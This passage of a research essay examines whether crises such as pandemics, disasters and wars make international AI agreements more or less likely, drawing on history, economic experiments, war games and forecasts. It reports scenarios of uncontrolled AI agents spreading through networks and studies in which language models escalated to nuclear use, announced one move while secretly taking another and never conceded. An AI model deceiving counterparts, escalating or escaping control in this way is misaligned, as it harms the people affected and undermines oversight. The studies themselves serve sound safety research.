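Covid-19 threatened every country, but governments still competed for vaccines. By late 2020, rich countries with about 14% of the world's people had reserved roughly half of the doses manufacturers had promised. COVAX, a program for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. India, its main supplier, stopped most exports in spring 2021 because of its own outbreak. An official who sent doses abroad would have had to explain the decision to citizens whose relatives were dying.

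Governments then tried to write better rules for the next pandemic. According to the World Health Organization, its members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. But countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the resulting vaccines.

On May 1, 2026, WHO (2026) announced that the negotiators needed more time. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported a warning by one of the Pandemic Agreement's architects that delay could endanger it. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, reported that September's talks were friendly but ended without consensus, and that delegates saw no reason to rush. The target is now May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment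 to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency. The United States has left WHO.

The pandemic did lead governments to strengthen the older International Health Regulations, with changes that took effect in September 2025. As with Chernobyl, governments found it easier to improve an existing system than to agree on a new one. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the wider failure to arguments about where the virus came from, distrust of experts, and governments blaming each other.

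### Research on larger numbers of disasters

Ilan Kelman, a disaster researcher, has studied many cases in which a disaster struck countries or groups in conflict. In *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012), he concludes that disasters can speed up existing talks but seldom start new ones, and that other political factors usually matter more in the long run.

Greece and Turkey became much friendlier after earthquakes hit both countries in 1999 and each sent rescuers to the other, but their foreign ministers had started talking before the first earthquake. The tsunami of December 2004 allows a closer comparison because it hit two places with civil wars on the same day. In Aceh, Indonesia, the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement within eight months, building on secret contacts that began before the tsunami. In Sri Lanka, the two sides quarreled over how to share the aid and were back at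 war in 2006. Aceh suffered far more deaths, which may explain part of the difference.

The disasters Kelman studied were mostly unrelated to the disputes. A disaster caused by AI would involve the technology under negotiation, so it might have a stronger effect, as Chernobyl did.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing events" for sudden, harmful and fairly rare events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he examined how the US Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Attention rose after many of them, but the response depended on who was ready to use that attention. An organized group of scientists and engineers brought proposals after earthquakes, while no comparable group existed for hurricanes. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for oil spills when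 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

Birkland also found that some groups use the attention to expand an issue while others work to contain it. After a serious AI accident, developers would probably argue that it was an isolated mistake, and they would have more money than most of their opponents.

This research concerns one country's laws, which a majority can pass over the objections of the losers. A treaty needs the consent of every state that matters, so it should face greater obstacles.

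### Five conditions for an agreement

Five conditions seem to matter for whether a crisis produces an agreement. First, the danger has passed or paused, so leaders have time to negotiate. Second, both sides see the danger as shared. Third, a proposal is ready. Fourth, each side can check whether the other complies. Fifth, the leaders can get their own legislatures, armed forces and industries to go along with the agreement. The table applies these conditions to the cases, and some of the entries are debatable.

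| Case | Danger passed or paused | Seen as shared | Proposal ready | Can be checked | Leaders can deliver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed within 8 months |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed after 9 months |
| Full test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | Failed |
| Chernobyl conventions, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Adopted after 5 months |
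| G20 rescue, 2008–09 | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Agreed within 7 months |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Doubtful | Failed |
| Inspections after Sverdlovsk | Yes | No | No | No | Doubtful | Failed |
| Vaccine sharing, 2020–21 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly failed |

In every success, both sides saw the danger as shared and could more or less tell whether the other was keeping its promises, while at least one of these conditions was missing in every failure. Having a proposal ready helped but wasn't enough, since the Baruch Plan was ready and still failed.

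The G20 is an exception to the first condition, because its leaders acted while banks were still failing. Stimulus spending and emergency loans almost immediately helped the countries that provided them. But a limit on weapons or AI requires each side to give something up and trust the other to do the same, which is much harder during an emergency.

These conditions come from cases whose results were already known, so it is no surprise that they fit. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but there are only eight cases. The condition "seen as shared" is especially easy to misjudge, because a danger tends to look shared once countries have agreed about it. A fairer test would be to rate new crises before anyone knows the outcome, and the AI incidents and summits of 2026 offered a first chance. If rivals kept to a limit that neither could check, or failed to agree when all five conditions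 held, the list would need changing.

### Waiting for an AI crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues applied this history to AI in March 2026, arguing that binding global rules were close to impossible under existing conditions. This was because the United States and China each put national advantage first, smaller powers wanted access to the technology more than limits on it, and international institutions could not enforce anything. Better summits would not change those interests, but a disaster might, by making inaction too damaging and weakening the people who normally block a deal.

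They do not want a crisis, but they advise preparing for one by drafting treaties that governments could adopt quickly, agreeing in advance on which uses of AI are unacceptable, and giving AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency. They also recommend tools for shutting down a model and private channels between rival governments, similar to the hotline.

Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to 60% if a good draft already exists, and from 1% to 5% if none does. Writing the draft would add 9 percentage points in quiet times and 55 after a crisis. The real numbers are unknown, but if Kelman and Birkland are right, the pattern is plausible, and most of the benefit of a crisis goes to people who had prepared.

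It's less clear that agreements require a crisis. No disaster prompted the 1959 treaty in which twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica and allow inspections. But neither superpower had much to lose there, which is not true of AI.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is probably the closest of Wilkinson and colleagues' cases to an AI incident. WannaCry, a malicious program, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack helped clarify that states should not target hospitals and other essential services, but governments had already drawn up the relevant UN norms in 2015.

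A bigger incident would not necessarily lead to stronger agreements. Covid-19 killed many millions of people and led to weak agreements, while the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which Soviet forces shot down one American pilot, led to two strong ones within a year. The leaders in 1962 clearly saw what disaster could follow.

The first serious AI crisis may also be too large to lead to an agreement. If people lost control of an AI system and could not stop it, there might be no later period in which to negotiate. A crisis helps diplomacy only if it is alarming enough to change minds and small enough to end, and nobody can ensure that the first one will be both.

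The other objection is that each side may blame the other. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves think agreement is least likely when the origin of a crisis is in dispute, and the origin of an AI incident could be very hard to establish. If an AI system shut down a power grid in China, Chinese officials would have to decide whether an American company had made a mistake or the American government had ordered an attack. In the race models, enmity would fall if they concluded it was a mistake and rise if they concluded it was an attack. Sverdlovsk and Covid-19 suggest that the government that controls the evidence may withhold it.

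Checking compliance would be difficult as well. Inspectors could probably find a very large data center, much as instruments could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere. They would have more trouble detecting research into better algorithms, which needs fewer chips and could continue in ordinary offices. A limit on the largest training runs might push developers toward work that is harder to detect, just as the test ban moved nuclear tests underground.

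Time could also be short. The Chernobyl conventions took five months, with most of the thinking already done, and the convention on reactor safety took eight years. The race in Gan's model lasts 18 months, which could be enough for a five-month negotiation but is far too short for an eight-year one.

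## Experiments on people under threat

A frightening event leaves officials little time to negotiate, and it may also change how they think and whom they are willing to help. Historians can't rerun a crisis without the fear to isolate its effects, but experimenters can approximate this on a small scale by randomly choosing who faces a threat.

### Habit under pressure

*Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argued that individuals, groups and organizations react to threats in much the same way. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people higher up. Both changes push them toward the response they know best. The argument was based on a review of earlier research, including laboratory work on stress, not on new data.

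Later studies partly support the theory. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* tested it on organizations and found that threats had the predicted effects, while opportunities did not. Large gaps remain, even though the theory is more than forty years old. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the literature and asked researchers to work out which threats cause rigidity, in what circumstances, and how it develops over time.

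If the theory is right, a threat makes people fall back on habit, which isn't always reckless. A laboratory that has always tested its models thoroughly might keep doing so during a war, while one used to releasing a model every few months would probably continue that too. The narrowing of control is more worrying, because it removes people who could object, as at Mayak. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) suggests that training can help. One of its examples is crew resource management, in which airline crews practice speaking up when they think the captain is wrong, though they have to do this before the emergency.

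### Deadlines and risk-taking

*How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* combines 213 results from 83 papers and 65,574 people. Time pressure made people take fewer risks in 61.5% of the results and more risks in 38.5%. It was more likely to make people cautious if the deadline was vague, if they had read about the danger instead of experiencing it, or if the experimenters described the outcomes as losses. All three could be true of a government worrying about advanced AI. More fearful people also took somewhat fewer risks, with an average correlation of about 0.22 across 136 results from about 9,500 people.

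This is evidence against the simplest version of the corner-cutting argument, in which fear makes people careless. But these experiments usually make it obvious which choice is safe. A leader who fears an enemy's AI more than an accident may think skipping tests is the cautious choice, like the government in Katzke and Futerman's example that goes ahead because waiting looks more dangerous.

People also seem to care about ending up no worse off than they started. *Tempus Fugit* reports two experiments in which time pressure did not affect choices between gains but made people more cautious about losses. When a gamble could end in a gain or a loss, time pressure made them more averse to losses and more eager for gains, depending on how the experimenters described the gamble. A government that thinks it is losing the race might therefore accept a gamble that offers a chance of catching up,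 although the participants in these experiments were not competing with a rival.

### Paying to avert a shared loss

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk game, which tests whether a group will pay to prevent a disaster that would hit all of its members. Six students each got €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the total reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability set at 90%, 50% or 10%.

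Five of ten groups reached the target when the loss was 90% likely, one of ten when it was 50% likely, and none when it was 10% likely. The payoffs explain much of this difference. If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the loss is 90% likely, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%. Refusing to pay was therefore the better choice at 10% and no worse on average at 50%. The 90% result is disappointing because half the groups failed even though cooperation would have left players with more money on average.

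Players in the game could lose at most €40, only twice the fair share. If they had stood to lose €400, even a 10% risk would have been worth €20 to prevent. Few people think that an AI catastrophe is 90% likely, so restraint depends a lot on whether leaders believe that a catastrophe would be far worse than falling behind.

A threat doesn't bring people together by itself, either. *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2024) found no change in cooperation when players in an online game about paying into a shared fund faced possible disaster.

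### An unknown danger line

Milinski's players knew that €120 would avert the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know how much is enough. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student €31. A student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip a student bought paid all ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

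A fair share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost €6. If everyone buys that many, each player ends with

$$31 - 6 + 150 \times 0.05 = €32.50$$

If nobody buys any, each ends with €16. If one player holds back a single €1 chip, that player saves €0.95, after subtracting the €0.05 the chip would have paid back, but this leaves the group at 149 and triggers the €15 loss. So nobody has a reason to hold back as long as the others pay.

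In another version, a computerized wheel picked the threshold after the students had bought their chips, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. The group could still guarantee its safety by buying all 200 chips, which would leave each player with €30. But a player who held back one €1 chip still saved €0.95, and now raised the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15. Every player could make the same calculation about each further chip.

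When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. Ten of those 20 groups did not know how large the loss would be, and all ten avoided it. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups made the loss certain. The other four left it at least 80% likely, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun.

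Uncertainty about the threshold also made promises less reliable. When the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 and the loss was fixed at €15, the students proposed that their group buy an average of 166 chips, but the groups bought an average of 77. About 82% of the students bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known. An ambitious declaration about AI safety may therefore be a poor predictor of what its signatories will do.

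Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. If the loss is $X$ and the threshold can fall anywhere in a range of $R$ chips, holding back one expensive chip adds $X/R$ to a player's expected loss. Full cooperation is stable only if that is at least the €0.95 saved:

$$\frac{X}{R} \geq 0.95$$

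With a loss of €15, the range can be at most about 15.8 chips wide. The results changed almost exactly where the formula predicted.

| Possible thresholds | Expected loss from holding back one €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

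For AI, the threshold would be the level of ability at which people lose control of a system. Nobody knows where it is, and estimates of it vary much more than those in these games. Managers at each developer can reason that one more model adds only a little to the danger, just as each student could about one more chip. A crisis that stopped governments from sharing test results would make the threshold even harder to find.

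The same formula predicts that, with a range of 100 chips, cooperation would become stable if the loss rose from €15 to €95, though nobody has run the experiment with stakes that high. The harm from losing control of AI could exceed the harm from a delay by a much wider margin than a €95 loss would create in the game, so leaders who believed in the danger might hold back even if they had only a vague idea of where it began. Tan's model leads to the opposite conclusion because it assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the danger.

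Governments could also rely less on fear. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. An AI agreement might similarly restrict those countries' access to advanced chips, if the countries that make the chips still worked together.

### Warnings that arrive partway through

A warning shot from AI might help by showing roughly where the danger starts. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such knowledge helps, using a version of Milinski's game with 240 people in groups of six. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups gave $120 or more.

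Some groups began with the wide range and got a surprise warning halfway through. A vague warning, which narrowed the range to $84–$156, left the share at 40%, while a precise warning, which narrowed it to $108–$132, raised the share to 70%. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance.

The next experiment, Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, was larger and had less encouraging results. In it, 750 people played in groups of five. Some groups started with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They gave much more after the warning, but only 28% of groups reached 150 after a vague warning and 36% after a precise one. Those rates were hardly better than the 28% among groups that faced a threshold between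 100 and 200 from the start.

By then it was almost too late, because the rules limited a group to 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had given 50 in the first half needed every player to give the maximum in every remaining round. Governments could end up in the same position if an AI incident revealed a nearby danger when they were years behind on safety research and training inspectors.

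Even when groups knew from the beginning that they had to reach 150 tokens, which would have taken three-quarters of everything they owned, only 64% did. Uncertainty reduced contributions much less when the threshold was about 100 tokens. All groups gave at least 100 when the threshold was fixed, and 80% still did when it was uncertain. Cooperation therefore withstands uncertainty better than the German results suggest when restraint requires fairly little sacrifice. War probably makes restraint a greater sacrifice, because each month of delay could help the enemy.

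### Cooperation after war

Because researchers can't expose people to war at random, they compare people who suffered different amounts of violence in the same war. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed 16 such studies. People who had experienced more violence tended to join more local groups, take on more responsibility in their communities and behave more generously in experimental games. The effect did not fade with time.

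Sierra Leone's civil war, which ended in 2002, is one of the best-studied cases. In a survey of more than 10,000 households, people whose families had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings. In a separate experiment, adults divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous person. Eight years after the violence, its victims were 23 percentage points less selfish than other people when the recipient came from their own village. There was no comparable difference when the recipient came from a distant village. Children in Georgia showed the same pattern six months after the 2008 war with Russia. They were more generous toward classmates but not toward outsiders.

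In a study of young street soccer players in Sierra Leone, those who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and they were more likely to get a yellow or red card. In Tajikistan, where neighbors had fought each other, violence was associated with less trust between people from the same village, especially where the two sides lived close together.

The violence may not have caused these differences. Attackers may have targeted community leaders, who were already cooperative, and less cooperative people may have moved away. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* reduces this problem by studying Turkish conscripts, who don't choose where they serve. It concludes that violence makes people more parochial, meaning more inclined to favor their own group, but is not enough on its own to make them cooperative.

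A much larger review, *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), also weakens the optimistic conclusion. It combined original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. Exposure to violence was associated with more participation in social groups, though selective publication may have exaggerated this. Exposure did not increase voting, altruism or trust in people generally. It consistently increased hostility toward wartime enemies and attachment to one's own side, including in the studies best able to identify causes.

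In the race models' terms, war seems to lower enmity within a side and raise it between sides. That might help a government persuade its own AI companies to share safety research, but it might also make an agreement with the enemy harder to reach. Barceló found little sign that people became more hostile to groups outside the conflict, so neutral countries might still be acceptable as inspectors or go-betweens.

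### Students, villagers and governments

None of the participants was a national leader. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were anonymous, had equal resources and could send one another only numbers. Governments know their rivals, talk for months and can punish a broken promise, all of which should make cooperation easier. But they also differ in power, and unlike the students, some have enemies and would gain from a rival's loss.

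The studies of war apply less directly to AI policy. They mostly measure, years after the fighting, how victims treat people they might meet. In a crisis, officials who may never have been near the front would make the decisions about AI.

Fernández Domingos and Han's race game is closer to the AI case than the other experiments, but a better test would let one player's mistake ruin both players and would randomly assign some pairs to a hostile contest beforehand. This would directly measure whether hostility makes people skip precautions when everyone stands to lose. Using officials as players, as some war games do, would bring the test closer still.

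One experiment tried to make players in a collective-risk game more like politicians. Each player represented other people, who could vote the representative out after each game. Voters tended to elect selfish representatives, who paid less than their share, and fairer representatives made up almost all of the shortfall. Extra payments can fill a gap in a common fund, but a careful AI developer can't make up for a rival's missing safety tests by running twice as many of its own.

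## War games and forecasts

War games can include people missing from most of these experiments, such as officials who have sat in real crisis meetings. Players face an invented emergency, argue about it and decide what to do. Forecasters instead estimate how likely an event is. Both methods collect expert judgment about events that nobody has experienced.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build AI that transforms the world, began as a free-form exercise in 2018. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues later gave it fixed rules. Some teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and others play developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each turn, a team divides its resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. It also chooses policies and acts against other teams, sometimes in secret. Facilitators decide the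 results, partly by rolling dice.

The lead facilitators oversaw 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They found that races made the game world less stable, and that good endings almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Hacking could decide a game, and an unexpected crisis could completely change its course.

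These findings are patterns that three facilitators noticed and described in structured interviews, so we can't tell whether teams neglected safety in half of the games or in nearly all of them.

The rules of a war game also determine part of the result. If a team rushes out an unsafe system and the dice produce a catastrophe, that outcome reflects what the designers already believed about AI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He may be right, but the link between chip controls and war was his judgment rather than a finding from the game. The players' choices are better evidence, since they often raced even though they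 knew it was dangerous.

### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND runs shorter exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly another name for advanced AI. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people, often playing the US president's senior security advisers, face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The crisis usually gets worse halfway through. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

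*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried most about human safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

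This fits the race models, in which a bigger prize for the winner makes the race more dangerous. But players who already distrusted China may have been readier to believe in a lasting advantage. The players also disagreed about what to do, although they all faced the same emergency, so a crisis doesn't push everyone toward racing.

A second report in the series, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four runs of a scenario about losing control of AI. A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and water systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer networks around the world.

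The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

They thought it would be very hard to mobilize against China while also seeking its close cooperation. This is one way a crisis could make the transition more dangerous. Officials might wait for evidence about a strange cyberattack in a calm year, but during a confrontation over Taiwan they would probably suspect China first. Their response would then rule out the cooperation they needed to contain the AI.

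The players also doubted that the government could analyze a rogue model quickly or shut down the machines it had taken over, because most AI experts work for private companies. Their doubts support the worry that governments cannot oversee the technology, although this problem existed before the imaginary crisis began. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government employees, and 11 of those were in the same run.

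*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same method with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to cyberattacks that criminals had carried out with a government-backed AI model. The officials depended on the model's developer for information, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Agreements reached beforehand would avoid that delay, much as drafts prepared before the Chernobyl accident sped up the talks that followed it.

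None of these exercises can show how much difference a crisis makes, because every group faced one. RAND could test this by randomly assigning players to two versions of a game with the same AI breakthrough, only one of which includes a collapse in relations with China. Over hundreds of runs, it could compare how often players skipped safety tests in each version. But Girven says the exercises are meant to help people prepare, rather than to predict what will happen.

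### Language models as crisis advisers

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These games provide little evidence about how a president would behave, but they are relevant to the danger that leaders in a hurry may ask an AI system for advice. Armed forces already use such systems.

The best-known early test was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, one model controlled eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five models tested, now several generations old, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

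*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts who played the same game about a US-China conflict. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just state a team's moves. The models did not reproduce the effects of the players' backgrounds, so a government could not use them to learn how a particular group of officials would act.

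In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

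Twelve of the games had a deadline, and nine did not. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, counting a game against itself, and in all of its games with one. In most experiments on people, by contrast, time pressure led to caution. The difference may be that a model behind at the deadline faced certain defeat, the kind of situation in which a desperate government would want advice.

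However, Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them at random, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Some of the scenarios with deadlines also involved fear of a first strike or a government fighting for survival, which might lead to escalation without any deadline.

The rules also made war more likely. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an internet forum, points out that any nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Accidents never made a move milder. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. The critique is fair about those two wars, but accidents don't explain why the models never made a concession.

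A small test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also suggests that the rules matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, so they don't know which difference from Payne's game mattered.

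If goals are the cause, the danger remains, because a government at war has goals of this kind. An official who asked a model how to win before Friday would give it both an aim and a deadline. Testing a model only on calm, open-ended questions could therefore fail to show how it would behave as an adviser in an emergency.

### Numbers for war and for AI catastrophe

Ord's guess that great power war accounts for a tenth of existential risk covers all sources of that risk, not just AI. In *The Precipice*, he put the existential risk from AI at one in ten. If war accounted for the same share of AI risk, it would contribute about one percentage point of that. But Ord did not break down his guess by source, and war could easily matter more or less for AI than for engineered diseases.

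In 2022, Stephen Clare estimated the chance of a direct war between great powers this century at about 45%. He put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at around 10%, and the chance of one that would kill everyone at about 1%.

The transition to advanced AI may take only a small part of the century. If the 45% were spread evenly over the remaining 78 years, the chance of a great power war in any given decade would be

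$$1 - 0.55^{10/78} \approx 7\%$$

and in any three years it would be about 2%. The real danger is probably not spread evenly, because AI itself could raise tension just when the transition begins. There are also many more crises than great power wars. A pandemic or a war scare could distract governments or frighten them into a race without a single shot between major powers.

Ord's and Clare's guesses together imply that a great power war would add about 3.7 percentage points of existential risk if it happened. That is war's overall contribution of 1.67 points (one in 60) divided by its 45% chance of happening. The figure would be lower if tension does much of its damage without a war, as Clare argues. This is arithmetic on two people's guesses, so it is a check on whether they are consistent and not new evidence.

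Nobody seems to have published a forecast that directly tests the claim about crises by comparing the chance of AI catastrophe with and without a great power war, or with good and bad relations between the United States and China. Such a forecast would need careful wording, because someone asked for the risk "if there is a war" might picture a war caused by dangerous AI and give a high number for that reason. Ord's imaginary button, which removes war, avoids this problem.

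Forecasters disagree widely even about the simpler question of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would happen by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

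The same tournament asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035, but it happened in July 2025. The experts were closer, but that doesn't show that they are right about extinction, and nobody can score those forecasts. Forecasts of what would follow a war can't be scored either if the war doesn't happen.

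### A worked calculation

Even without reliable numbers, we can work out which ones matter. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a severe crisis during the transition, and that the chance of AI catastrophe is 10% in a crisis and 6% without one. The total risk is

$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 6\% = 7.2\%$$

If crises were impossible, the risk would be 6%, so they contribute 1.2 percentage points, or a sixth of the total risk. In general, crises contribute $c\,(p_1 - p_0)$, where $c$ is the chance of a crisis, $p_1$ is the risk during one and $p_0$ is the risk without one.

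Catastrophes that happen during a crisis make up 42% of the total risk (3 of 7.2 percentage points). That share greatly overstates how much crises add to the risk, because most of those catastrophes would have happened anyway, given the 6% risk in quiet times.

| Change to the example | Chance of crisis | Risk in a crisis | Risk without one | Total risk | Added by crises (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
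| None | 30% | 10% | 6% | 7.2% | 1.2 |
| Crises are twice as likely | 60% | 10% | 6% | 8.4% | 2.4 |
| Crises are more harmful | 30% | 20% | 6% | 10.2% | 4.2 |
| AI is ten times safer overall | 30% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.72% | 0.12 |
| Crises help on balance | 30% | 5% | 6% | 5.7% | −0.3 |

If AI were ten times safer both with and without a crisis, crises would still account for a sixth of the risk. The most important disagreement for the causal claim is over how much higher the risk is during a crisis, and whether it is higher at all. The calculation also assumes that the crisis causes the whole difference. If half of it came from something else that caused both the crisis and the AI danger, preventing crises would lower the risk by only 0.6 points.

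An average can also hide large differences between crises. Suppose half of all crises lead to a race and raise the risk to 16%, while the other half lead to an agreement and lower it to 4%. The average is still 10%, but the risk is four times as high after one kind of crisis as after the other. This split may fit the historical record better than a single number does, since a test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis and an arms race followed the atomic bomb.

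The same arithmetic helps a government decide what to do. Reducing the chance of a crisis from 30% to 20% would lower the total risk by 0.4 percentage points. Reducing the risk during a crisis from 10% to 8% would lower the total by 0.6 points, and a government has more control over the risk during a crisis. It may be unable to stop a war between other countries, but it can decide in advance that its AI inspectors will keep working through one.

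## Military AI under wartime urgency in 2026

The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, while its armed forces were adopting commercial AI models as fast as they could. Their actions that year are direct evidence about corner-cutting and militarized AI development.

### The January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (also called the Department of Defense), signed an AI strategy for the whole department. It was one of three memoranda that day, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes as a wartime-speed agenda in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the strategy, Hegseth calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

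He ordered seven main projects. One would use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million soldiers and civilian staff. Most of the orders had deadlines:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each service, command and agency picks at least three more AI projects to speed up | 30 days |
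| The Pentagon's AI office sets benchmarks for whether models answer objectively | 90 days |
| Every new AI contract allows "any lawful use" | 180 days |
| The seven main projects give their first demonstrations | 6 months |
| The newest commercial models are in use | 30 days after their public release |

The AI office has to report each month on how quickly the main projects deploy and update their systems. A system's future funding will depend largely on how much people use it and how it affects missions. The unclassified text sets no target for errors or reliability, though the classified annexes might. If program managers have to report speed every month but never have to report failures, they have a reason to shorten tests.

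Hegseth also wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that lists testing and certification alongside contracting and hiring. He seems to have counted testing as a blocker, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though the wording could also mean that blockers slow testing down. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Seven weeks before the United States went to war, he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

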